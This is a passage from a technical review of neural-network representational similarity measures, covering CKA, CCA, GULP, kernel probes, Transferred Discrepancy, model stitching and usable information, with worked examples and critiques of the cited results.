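| SVCCA, mean correlation | 9.9% |
| CCA, mean correlation | 1.4% |

This 2019 result is a large part of the case for CKA, but the percentages make it look more general than it is. Kornblith and colleagues used the training R², which approaches 1 for any target when the source layer has nearly as many neurons as there are images. A held-out R² might have done better. When they repeated the test on transformers, whose layers all had the same width, every measure did clearly better than chance, and one version of CCA was among the best.

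Removing CKA's denominator makes it depend on the scale of the activations, and this change alone reduces the correct matches from 99.3% to 22.2% (third row). The uniform gap C also lacks this normalisation, so its raw values would probably be a poor guide to which layers correspond.

Wu and colleagues found a similar ranking when they tested the measures on families of vision models. Linear CKA scored 3.91, cross-validated linear maps 2.09, projection-weighted CCA 1.55 and SVCCA 1.02. Representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience that, like CKA, compares pairwise similarities between inputs, scored 3.95.

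Wu and colleagues then combined all the measures into one network of similarities and reached 12.42. Their method repeatedly strengthens links between models that share neighbours, which sharpens clusters by design, so this number is hard to compare with the others.

A measure scores well on both tests if it is sensitive to differences in how networks arrange their inputs. The tests do not show that CKA is better at detecting shared information. If two families of models encode the same information at different strengths, a measure that ignores strength should give them a high score.

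### Features that share neurons

CKA and linear regression can both miss shared features when networks use superposition, which means storing more features than there are neurons by letting features share them. Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, worked out the effect for two networks that contain exactly the same n features. Each network mixes them into m neurons with its own random weights. If the features are independent and equally strong and the weights are Gaussian, CKA with unlimited data is about

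m / (m + n + 1).

With 1,000 features and 500 neurons, the CKA is 0.33. Two unrelated networks with 500 features had the same CKA on 1,000 samples, and the algebra is the same, with features in place of samples. Debiasing would remove the unrelated pair's chance agreement but not this pair's 0.33, because the 0.33 does not come from a small sample. A linear regression between the two mixtures has an R² of about 0.5, because a random 500-dimensional subspace contains about half of what the other network encodes.

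Similarity can fall without a loss of information. If only a few features are active on any input, a nonlinear method can often recover all of them from the neurons. The low R² is then due to the approximation error of linear maps.

Superposition can also give a pair of networks that shares more features a lower CKA than a pair that shares fewer. Suppose two networks share all of their 1,000 features but have only 100 neurons each. Their CKA is about 0.09. Two others share half of their 1,000 features but have 500 neurons each, and their CKA is about 0.17. Liu and colleagues found such reversals in simulations.

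Their evidence from real networks is weaker. They trained sparse autoencoders on pairs of vision models and used each model's sparse features to predict the other's activations. In most cases, this worked better than predicting from the raw activations. However, they had trained the autoencoders for each pair jointly, partly to reconstruct each model's activations from the other's sparse features. There were also twice as many sparse features as neurons. Both choices favour the sparse features even without superposition.

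If superposition is common, it could also explain why larger models have higher CKA. Larger models have more neurons per feature, so their CKA could rise without any increase in the features they share. Correcting for chance would not remove this effect.

### Similarity and the networks' training data

Umar and Laio avoided CKA and SVCCA in their study of training data because both are designed for linear correspondences. For simple two-layer linear networks, they derived a formula for the correlation between the representations of two networks trained on separate noisy data sets. Let α be the number of training samples divided by the number of input dimensions, and let SNR be the ratio of signal to noise. For α above 1, the correlation is

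SNR / (SNR + 1/(α − 1)).

With an SNR of 5, this is 0.33 at α = 1.1, 0.83 at α = 2 and 0.98 at α = 11. It is zero at α = 1, where the networks can only just fit their noisy data exactly. Noise in the training data can therefore give two networks unrelated representations even when their tasks and architectures are identical.

Below α = 1, less noise made the representations more similar but the predictions on new data worse. Morcos and colleagues found the opposite pattern. In groups of image classifiers of different widths, the distance under projection-weighted CCA had a correlation of −0.96 with test accuracy, so more similar networks were more accurate. The two results are consistent because Morcos and colleagues varied network width, while the other study varied the training data.

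### Strong features and important features

CKA and regression both treat variance as a sign of importance. The central example in *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) is a small network that learned to compute two properties of its input, one easy (a linear function) and one hard (a highly nonlinear function). It computed both perfectly on new inputs. In the layer just before the output, the easy property explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one about 5%.

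If each property had its own direction, the formulas above would give the easy property 10 times the weight of the hard one in a regression that predicts this layer. CKA between two such networks would give it 100 times the weight, because the strengths in the two networks are multiplied. CCA would weight both properties equally, but it would give the same weight to any direction of pure noise.

Lampinen and colleagues report that, in representational similarity analysis, a network trained on both an easy and a hard property looked very similar to networks trained only on the easy one and very different from networks trained only on the hard one. In another comparison, networks trained on the same hard tasks resembled one another less than they resembled networks trained on easy tasks.

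Part of the reason is that networks learn easy features first, and features learned early take up more variance. The difference shrank when networks were trained on the hard property first. When a particular feature matters, it is safer to test for it directly, for instance with a probe, or to use a measure such as GULP, which compares what two representations can predict.

The other part of the reason is that networks can compute the same nonlinear function in ways that preserve different information, which would be true even if all directions had equal weight. For example, two networks might both compute "exactly one of p and q is true" without error. The first might have a feature for "p but not q" and another for "q but not p", so it represents the case where both are true in the same way as the case where neither is. The second might have features for "p or q" and "p and q", so it does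 not distinguish "only p" from "only q". If the four cases are equally likely, the mean canonical correlation between the two representations is 0.5 and their CKA is 0.2. Linear regression explains a third of the variance in either direction, and no nonlinear map can explain more.

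## Measures based on prediction error in further tasks

Regression between representations weights each feature by its variance, but a task may depend on a feature that varies little. Suppose that a full network represents pictures of cats and dogs with two independent features, a and b, while a brightness network represents only a. Feature a is the brightness of the picture and has a variance of 99. Feature b is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and there are equally many of each, so its variance is 1. The brightness network predicts the full network's features with an R² of 0.99, yet no classifier built on the brightness network can tell cats from dogs better than chance.

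Several measures therefore compare what two representations can predict, or test whether one can replace the other inside a working network.

### GULP

Boix-Adserà, Lawrence and colleagues (2022), in *GULP*, define a distance based on ridge regressions for many tasks at once. A task here is any function η of the input whose mean square is at most 1, such as b. For each task, imagine one ridge regression on each representation, both with the penalty λ and unlimited data. If p₁ and p₂ are their predictions, the distance is the largest root-mean-square disagreement over all tasks:

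d = sup over η of √E[(p₁(x) − p₂(x))²].

Before the comparison, each representation is centred and scaled to a total variance of 1. The full network's features then have variances of 0.99 and 0.01, and the brightness network's single feature has a variance of 1.

When a task lies along a principal direction with variance v, ridge regression predicts the correct values multiplied by a shrinkage factor of v/(v + λ). When the task is to predict b, the full network gives b × 0.01/(0.01 + λ) and the brightness network gives 0, which is the largest difference between the two networks' predictions on any task.

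| Penalty λ | Largest disagreement |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.01 |

The penalty λ determines how strong a feature must be to affect the distance. Boix-Adserà and colleagues saw this effect when they compared networks of different widths and depths trained on handwritten digits. With λ = 10⁻⁶, the distance mostly sorted the networks by the rank of their features, and with λ = 10⁻² it grouped them by depth.

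If the distance between two networks is d, the root-mean-square errors of their ridge regressions differ by at most d on any task with a mean square of at most 1. But even when d is small, both regressions may be equally bad. With λ = 1, the full network's prediction for b is only 0.0099 × b, so its error is almost as large as the brightness network's. The distance between these two networks is 0.01, yet the full network can classify every animal correctly, because the sign of its prediction is right for every picture, while the brightness network can only guess.

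#### A sum in place of a maximum

To calculate the distance, Boix-Adserà and colleagues use a formula that needs only covariances. Let wᵢ = vᵢ/(vᵢ + λ) be the shrinkage factor for direction i of the first network, let w′ⱼ be the factor for direction j of the second, and let oᵢⱼ be the squared overlap between these directions, as in the formulas for CKA and R². Then

d² = Σ wᵢ² + Σ w′ⱼ² − 2 Σ wᵢ w′ⱼ oᵢⱼ.

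They present this as an exact expression for the largest disagreement, but its value is generally larger than that disagreement. For example, if two networks have one feature each, the features are independent with variance 1, and λ = 0, the formula gives d² = 1 + 1 − 0 = 2, so d ≈ 1.41. For any task, however, one regression returns the task's component along the first feature and the other returns its component along the second. The mean squares of these components add up to at most 1, so the disagreement cannot exceed 1.

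The formula sums the squared disagreements over a complete set of uncorrelated tasks, whereas the definition takes the largest disagreement on any single task. With 500 independent features in each network instead of one, the formula gives 31.6, but the largest disagreement is still 1.

The guarantee still holds because the formula never gives too small a value. But ridge regression only shrinks, so two predictions of the same task can never differ by more than 1, and a computed distance above 1 gives no useful guarantee. The worst case is the largest singular value of the difference between two matrices, which are given below with the kernel version.

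#### Properties and tests

The GULP distance d satisfies the triangle inequality and does not change when either representation is rotated. For positive λ, it is zero only if a rotation maps one normalised representation onto the other. At λ = 0, for networks of equal width k, d² = 2k(1 − r), where r is the mean squared canonical correlation, so GULP, like CCA, ignores the strength of features. As λ grows, λ²d² approaches the average squared difference between the two networks' similarity matrices, which is the distance that Xiong and colleagues study.

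Boix-Adserà and colleagues tested whether GULP predicts disagreement on individual tasks. They gave 5,000 ImageNet photographs random labels, fitted a ridge regression to these labels on the representations from each of 37 pretrained networks, and measured how far the predictions differed on 3,000 other photographs. For every penalty they tried, GULP with the same penalty ranked the pairs of networks by disagreement more accurately than CKA or CCA. Random labels suit GULP because the expected squared disagreement over them is proportional to the sum in its formula. GULP may rank pairs less well for labels that people care about, because these are not random functions of the picture and GULP averages over all tasks.

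They also bound the error from using N samples. If all vectors have length at most 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ the estimate of d² is off by at most a constant times

(1/λ³) √(ln((k + l)/δ) / N),

where k and l are the widths of the two representations. With λ = 0.01, the first factor is a million. Even if the unspecified constant is 1, it would take about ten trillion samples to bring the bound below 1. In practice the estimates settle much sooner, and the experiments used 10,000 images. However, the convergence check compared smaller samples with the estimate from 10,000 images, so it could not reveal a bias that remains at that size. CCA has such a bias when networks are wide, and GULP with a small penalty probably shares it.

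### The kernel version

Linear probes miss information that a representation holds in nonlinear form. The Uniform Kernel Prober (UKP; Mukherjee and Sriperumbudur, 2025) keeps GULP's definition but replaces ridge regression with kernel ridge regression. A kernel measures the similarity of two vectors. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖u − v‖²/(2h)), where h sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. Kernel ridge regression predicts a new input's label from the labels of similar inputs, so it can fit nonlinear relations.

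For N inputs, let K₁ and K₂ be the N × N matrices of kernel values within each representation. Ridge regression multiplies the vector of labels by

H₁ = K₁(K₁ + NλI)⁻¹

for the first network and by the corresponding H₂ for the second. The estimated distance is the Frobenius norm of H₁ − H₂. With the dot product as the kernel, this is the estimate for GULP. The largest singular value of H₁ − H₂ gives the worst disagreement for labels of a fixed total size. As with GULP, the formula sums over tasks although the definition takes a maximum.

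The calculation needs no labels and works for networks of different widths. Mukherjee and Sriperumbudur give an estimation error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√N.

The choice of kernel determines which differences between representations affect the distance. Suppose that one network has two features p and q, each +1 or −1 at random, and another has p, q and their product pq. No linear probe on the first network can predict pq, so the GULP distance with λ = 0 is as large as possible. Regression with a Gaussian kernel and a tiny penalty can predict pq from either network, so the distance based on it is close to 0.

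The same flexibility can hide real differences. If each network maps each sampled input to a different vector, H₁ and H₂ both approach the identity matrix as the penalty shrinks, and the estimated distance approaches zero even for untrained networks. Nonlinear regression between representations has the same weakness.

Mukherjee and Sriperumbudur suggest a Gaussian kernel for image tasks in which rotating the image should not change the answer. The Gaussian kernel is invariant to rotations of the feature vectors, but rotating an image does not necessarily rotate its feature vector, so we cannot tell from the choice of kernel alone whether a network is insensitive to rotated images.

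### Transferred Discrepancy

*Transferred Discrepancy* (Feng, Zhai and colleagues, 2020), a predecessor of GULP, compares two representations on tasks the researcher chooses. For one task, it trains an output head on each representation and averages the squared difference between the heads' predictions. For a set of tasks, it takes the largest of these averages. This suits a researcher who knows what the representations are for, since differences that do not affect the chosen tasks do not count.

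For linear heads without a penalty, they also study the tasks that combine one linear function of each representation, with each function scaled to a variance of at most 1. With unlimited data and equal widths, the measure then converges to

max over j of 2(1 − σⱼ)(1 + σⱼ)²,

where the σⱼ are the canonical correlations. This limit behaves oddly. For two independent features it is 2, but for two features with a correlation of 1/3 it is 2.37, so the related pair looks more different than the unrelated one.

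The cause is the scale of the tasks. The sum of two correlated features has a larger variance than the sum of two independent ones, and this alone makes its predictions differ by more. Dividing by the task's variance, 2 + 2σ, gives 1 − σ², which falls steadily as the correlation rises. GULP avoids the problem by capping the size of the task.

Feng and colleagues compared networks that differed only in their random starting point. The networks made different predictions on later tasks, but these predictions became more similar when training included forms of data augmentation (such as adding altered copies of the images) that also improve performance on new data.

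### Model stitching

Model stitching joins part of one network to part of another and checks whether the result still works. Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi introduced it in 2015. It has three steps:

1. Cut both networks at a chosen layer. The source supplies the layers before its cut, which output Y1. The receiver supplies the layers after its cut, g₂, which normally take Y2 as input.
2. Fit a simple map s from Y1 to Y2, with both networks frozen. It is usually linear plus a constant. In convolutional networks, the same map applies at every position in the image.
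3. Run new inputs through the source's early layers, the map and g₂, and measure the performance on the receiver's task.

If R(·) is the population loss on the task, the excess stitching loss is

min over s of R(g₂(s(y1))) − R(g₂(y2)).

This measure is the increase in prediction error when the source's early layers replace the receiver's, using the best allowed map. It can be negative if the source's layers extract useful information that the receiver's early layers do not.

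#### When regression and the task disagree

Let the full network be the receiver, and let its later layers output b, which is positive for cats and negative for dogs. Direct matching fits the map by regression from Y1 to Y2, while task-loss matching trains the map to make the stitched network's outputs correct. The table uses squared error for both.

| Source | Map | R² of the match | Stitched accuracy |
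|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness only (a) | Direct matching, any linear map | 0.99 | 50% |
| Animal only (b) | Direct matching, any linear map | 0.01 | 100% |
| Copy of the full network | Direct matching, one intermediate number | 0.99 | 50% |
| Copy of the full network | Task-loss matching, one intermediate number | 0.01 | 100% |

With the brightness network as the source, the regression error is small but lies entirely along the direction that carries the label. Training on the task would not help either, because the source lacks that information. A source that represents only b leaves 99% of the receiver's variance unexplained but loses no accuracy on the task.

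In the last two rows, the source has all the information, but the map can pass on only one number. A map fitted by regression passes on brightness, which has the most variance, while a map trained on the task passes on the animal. Without the one-number limit, both methods would find a perfect map, so the choice between them matters most when the map is restricted or the match is imperfect.

### Bounds on the excess loss

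When the regression error is small enough, the task cannot fail. Insulla, Huang and Rosasco (2025), in *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment*, prove a bound of this kind for a task with squared error and a linear map s. They also assume that g₂ has a Lipschitz constant of at most κ. Let z be the correct output. For any input,

‖g₂(s(y1)) − z‖

≤ ‖g₂(s(y1)) − g₂(y2)‖ + ‖g₂(y2) − z‖

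≤ κ‖s(y1) − y2‖ + ‖g₂(y2) − z‖.

Taking root mean squares and choosing the s with the lowest regression loss gives

√R(stitched) ≤ √R(receiver) + κ√A,

where A is the lowest population loss, in squared error, of any linear map from Y1 to Y2. Squaring both sides and subtracting R(receiver) turns this into their bound on the excess:

excess ≤ κ²A + 2κ√(A · R(receiver)).

For the brightness network, κ = 1, A = 1 and the receiver's loss is 0, so the bound on the excess is 1. The best stitched model always outputs 0 and has a loss of 1, so the excess equals the bound. For the source that represents only b, A = 99 and the bound is 99, but the excess is 0. A low regression loss is sufficient but not necessary for good stitching.

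The bound is often weak because the Lipschitz constant κ can be large. If eight residual layers follow the cut and each can stretch distances by a factor of 1.5, κ can be as large as 25.6. With a root-mean-square regression error of 0.1, the bound on the extra task error is then 2.6, which is useless if the correct outputs lie between 0 and 1.

#### The link to kernel alignment

A is an unnormalised regression loss. Insulla and colleagues describe the result as a bound in terms of kernel alignment, the family of measures that includes CKA, though they note that A is similar to kernel alignment but not the same.

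The informal conclusion that similar alignment implies similar stitching holds for the regression loss, but not for CKA unless CKA is exactly 1. In the comparison of CKA with regression, one pair of networks had a CKA of 0.92, but a linear map between them left 90% of the variance unexplained, so the bound on the excess loss could be very large. Another pair had a CKA of 0.10 but an exact linear map between them, so A = 0 and the excess loss is at most zero.

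#### Linear outputs and differences in performance

A separate lemma concerns a cut just before a linear output layer. Suppose that both networks end in linear layers, W₁ and W₂, and that W₁ is the best one for the source. If the outputs of W₂ can vary independently, some linear map s satisfies W₂s = W₁. The stitched network then makes the same predictions as the source and has the same loss. Stitching at this layer therefore measures how well the source solves the task, not whether the two representations are alike.

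For earlier cuts, Insulla and colleagues also bound the difference in performance between the two networks. They assume that the stitching map and the receiver's later layers together compute a function that the source's own later layers could have computed, which is plausible when the source has more layers after its cut than the receiver does. The stitched network then cannot have a lower loss than the best model in the source's class. If the receiver is also the best model in its own class, the best loss in the source's class exceeds the receiver's loss by at most the excess stitching loss, so the bound above also applies to that difference.

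#### The number of samples

All these results concern population losses and the best possible map. The only result about finite samples in the paper is for kernel alignment. It says that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the alignment on n samples exceeds its population value by at most

√((32/n) ln(2/δ)).

This bound is false as stated. For n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05 it is 0.34, but two unrelated networks with 4,096 equally strong Gaussian features have an alignment of about 0.80 on 1,000 samples and 0 in the population. The statement omits a factor that appears in the appendix proof, which depends on the data and can be large for wide networks.

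### Direct matching and task-loss matching

#### The first results

In *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021), Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues compared the two ways of fitting the map on three types of convolutional network. For each type, they stitched together two copies trained from different random starting points. For task-loss matching, they started from the least-squares solution and trained the map to reproduce the receiver's own outputs.

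Task-loss matching almost always preserved the receiver's accuracy. In the worst case, a cut after the first layer of a ResNet-20, the receiver kept 80% of its accuracy. Direct matching did well at many layers but failed badly at several others. The researchers concluded that copies of a network have functionally similar representations at nearly every layer.

During task training, the regression fit worsened while the stitched network's performance improved. The fit had to worsen because training started from the least-squares optimum, but the improvement in performance shows that the regression had lost accuracy in directions that matter for the receiver's output. When the map was restricted to rank 4, 8 or 16, task-loss matching clearly outperformed regression, as in the last two rows of the table.

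They also stitched a network to itself and trained the map to lower the CKA between its output and the original activations while preserving accuracy. CKA fell below 0.7 with almost no effect on accuracy. A receiver can evidently work well with activations that differ considerably from those it normally gets.

#### Activations that the receiver never produces

This tolerance makes task-loss matching hard to interpret as a measure of similarity. In the cat-and-dog example, the receiver's output depends only on b, so the task loss does not penalise extreme values of the brightness feature. A map that sends (a, b) to (1,000b, b) gives perfect accuracy, although the receiver's own brightness feature rarely goes beyond ±20.

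In *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, Balogh and Jelasity (2024) examined whether this happens in practice. They trained ten ResNet-18 networks and ten small vision transformers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They repeated Kornblith and colleagues' test of matching layers between copies of a network, and added a version within a single network, where each layer should be most similar to itself.

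| Measure | Same network, ResNet | Same network, transformer | Other copy, ResNet | Other copy, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after task-loss matching | 63.8% | 24.2% | 35.3% | 10.0% |
| Accuracy after direct matching | 100% | 100% | 66.4% | 11.9% |
| Regression error, without the task | 100% | 100% | 92.5% | 25.2% |
| Linear CKA | 100% | 100% | 96.1% | 34.8% |
| Guessing | 12.5% | 8.3% | 12.5% | 8.3% |

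After task-loss matching, a transformer layer usually appeared more similar to some other layer than to itself. To find out why, Balogh and Jelasity trained detectors to distinguish a layer's normal activations from abnormal ones. In most cases, the detectors could almost perfectly separate the activations produced by task-loss matching from the receiver's own. Direct matching produced normal-looking activations whenever the stitched network performed well.

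These failures are a problem only if one treats stitched accuracy as a measure of similarity. A late layer that has already separated the classes may well be a better input to an earlier part of the same network than that part's usual input, and the high accuracy then correctly shows that the receiver can use it. Balogh and Jelasity still recommend task-loss matching as evidence of a lack of functional similarity. A map fitted by regression is unlikely to make the receiver work if a map trained on the task cannot.

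They favour direct matching as a compromise. In one test, they progressively removed a representation's weaker directions and checked whether each measure followed the resulting loss of accuracy in a linear classifier. The rank correlation was between 0.86 and 0.92 for direct stitching, depending on the network and data set, and between 0.63 and 0.90 for CKA. For matching layers across transformers, however, direct stitching was barely better than guessing.

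#### Stitching noise

A year later, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) showed in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead* that models trained for different tasks on different kinds of data can be successfully stitched into image classifiers. They even succeeded with random noise arranged in clusters. A likely reason is that a classifier needs only enough information to identify the class. If the source's vectors form one cluster per class, the map can send each cluster to a region where the receiver outputs the right label, whatever the clusters originally represented.

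Direct matching does not fully solve this problem, as Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025) report in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*. They used a normal classifier as the receiver and trained the source network on images with an added pixel whose colour indicated the class. The source network was hardly better than guessing on ordinary images. On images with the pixel, however, both fitting methods gave high agreement between the stitched network and the receiver at deep layers.

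Regression can succeed here because a classifier's late activations depend mostly on the class, and the pixel's colour predicts the class. The held-out loss is low for images with the pixel, but this does not show that the two networks use the same image features.

Their remedy is to change the images used to fit the map. For each training image, they start from random noise and adjust it until the source's activations at the cut almost match those for the original. They then fit the map to reproduce the receiver's response to this artificial image. If the receiver's response depends on details that don't affect the source's activations at the cut, it differs between the two images, and the map is fitted to the wrong targets. They still test the map on ordinary images.

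With this method, agreement for the source trained on pixel colours fell to chance at deep layers. Agreement between two ordinary classifiers trained from different starting points fell much less. Adversarially trained networks, which are trained to withstand small malicious changes to an image, were more similar to each other than ordinary networks were.

Some of the drop may instead arise because the artificial images start as noise, and a receiver may respond to them in ways that have little to do with the cues it uses in photographs. As a check, Athanasiadis and colleagues fitted maps on the artificial images with the original class labels, and these maps worked well. But this confirms only that the source treats the two images alike. They acknowledge that there is no known correct value of functional similarity against which to test the method.

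### Usable information

*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) connects stitching to V-information, which de Andrade and Bajić used in their work on image compression. Conditional V-information, I_V(Y2 → Z | Y1), is how much the lowest average penalty for predicting Z falls when the models in the set V can use Y2 as well as Y1.

Let V contain the receiver's later layers, with and without a stitching map in front. If the penalty is the cross-entropy −log h(z | y), the conditional information equals the excess stitching loss, or zero if the excess is negative. Stitching therefore measures how much task-relevant information the receiver's representation adds to the source's. The result depends on the direction of stitching, so Almudévar and Ortega stitch both ways and keep the lower ratio of stitched accuracy to the receiver's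 own accuracy.

The same approach gives R² when the models predict the other representation instead of a label, and their predictions are normal distributions of fixed width. The measure is again the lower of the two directions' values.

Almudévar and Ortega compared the two scores on 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 image models. As R² approached 1, so did the probability that the stitched network kept at least 95% of the receiver's accuracy. Many pairs with a low R² also kept their accuracy. They conclude that representational similarity is sufficient for functional similarity but not necessary. Their proof of sufficiency requires a perfect match, and an almost perfect one is not enough in general. For example, the brightness network has an R² of 0.99 in one direction and 1 in the other, but its stitched accuracy is 50%.

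Similarity also depends on how detailed the task is. Stitching the same networks together preserved performance at least as well for classifying objects into 20 broad groups as for classifying them into 100 types, apart from rare exceptions among the most similar pairs. Two representations that support the same fine distinctions also support the coarse ones derived from them, but agreement on a coarse task is little evidence of agreement on finer ones.

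### Losses, gaps and guarantees

None of these measures is a generalisation gap, so none is a version of the score C that de Andrade and colleagues propose. Most are population losses or differences between such losses, so unlike C, they do not vanish as the sample grows.

| Quantity | Type | Guarantee from finite samples |
|---|---|---|
| GULP and UKP | Disagreement between two predictors over the population | Error of order 1/√N, with a factor of 1/λ³ for GULP |
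| Transferred Discrepancy | Disagreement on a sample | A limit for unlimited data, but no rate |
| Loss of the best stitched network | Population loss | None for the best map |
| Excess stitching loss, conditional usable information | Difference between two population losses | None for the best map |
| A, in the stitching bound | Population loss of a regression | None in the stitching theory |

Once a researcher has fitted a map, a held-out test gives the same kind of guarantee as it does for regression between representations. With 10,000 held-out images, the measured accuracy is within 1.4 percentage points of the population accuracy with at least 95% probability, whether the researcher fitted the map by regression or on the task.

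The test does not show how close this map is to the best one. Least squares finds the map with the lowest training loss exactly, but task training can get stuck at a worse one. Csiszárik and colleagues found that some random starting points led to clearly worse stitched networks than others. A poor result after task-loss matching is therefore more convincing if several starting points, including the least-squares solution, lead to it.
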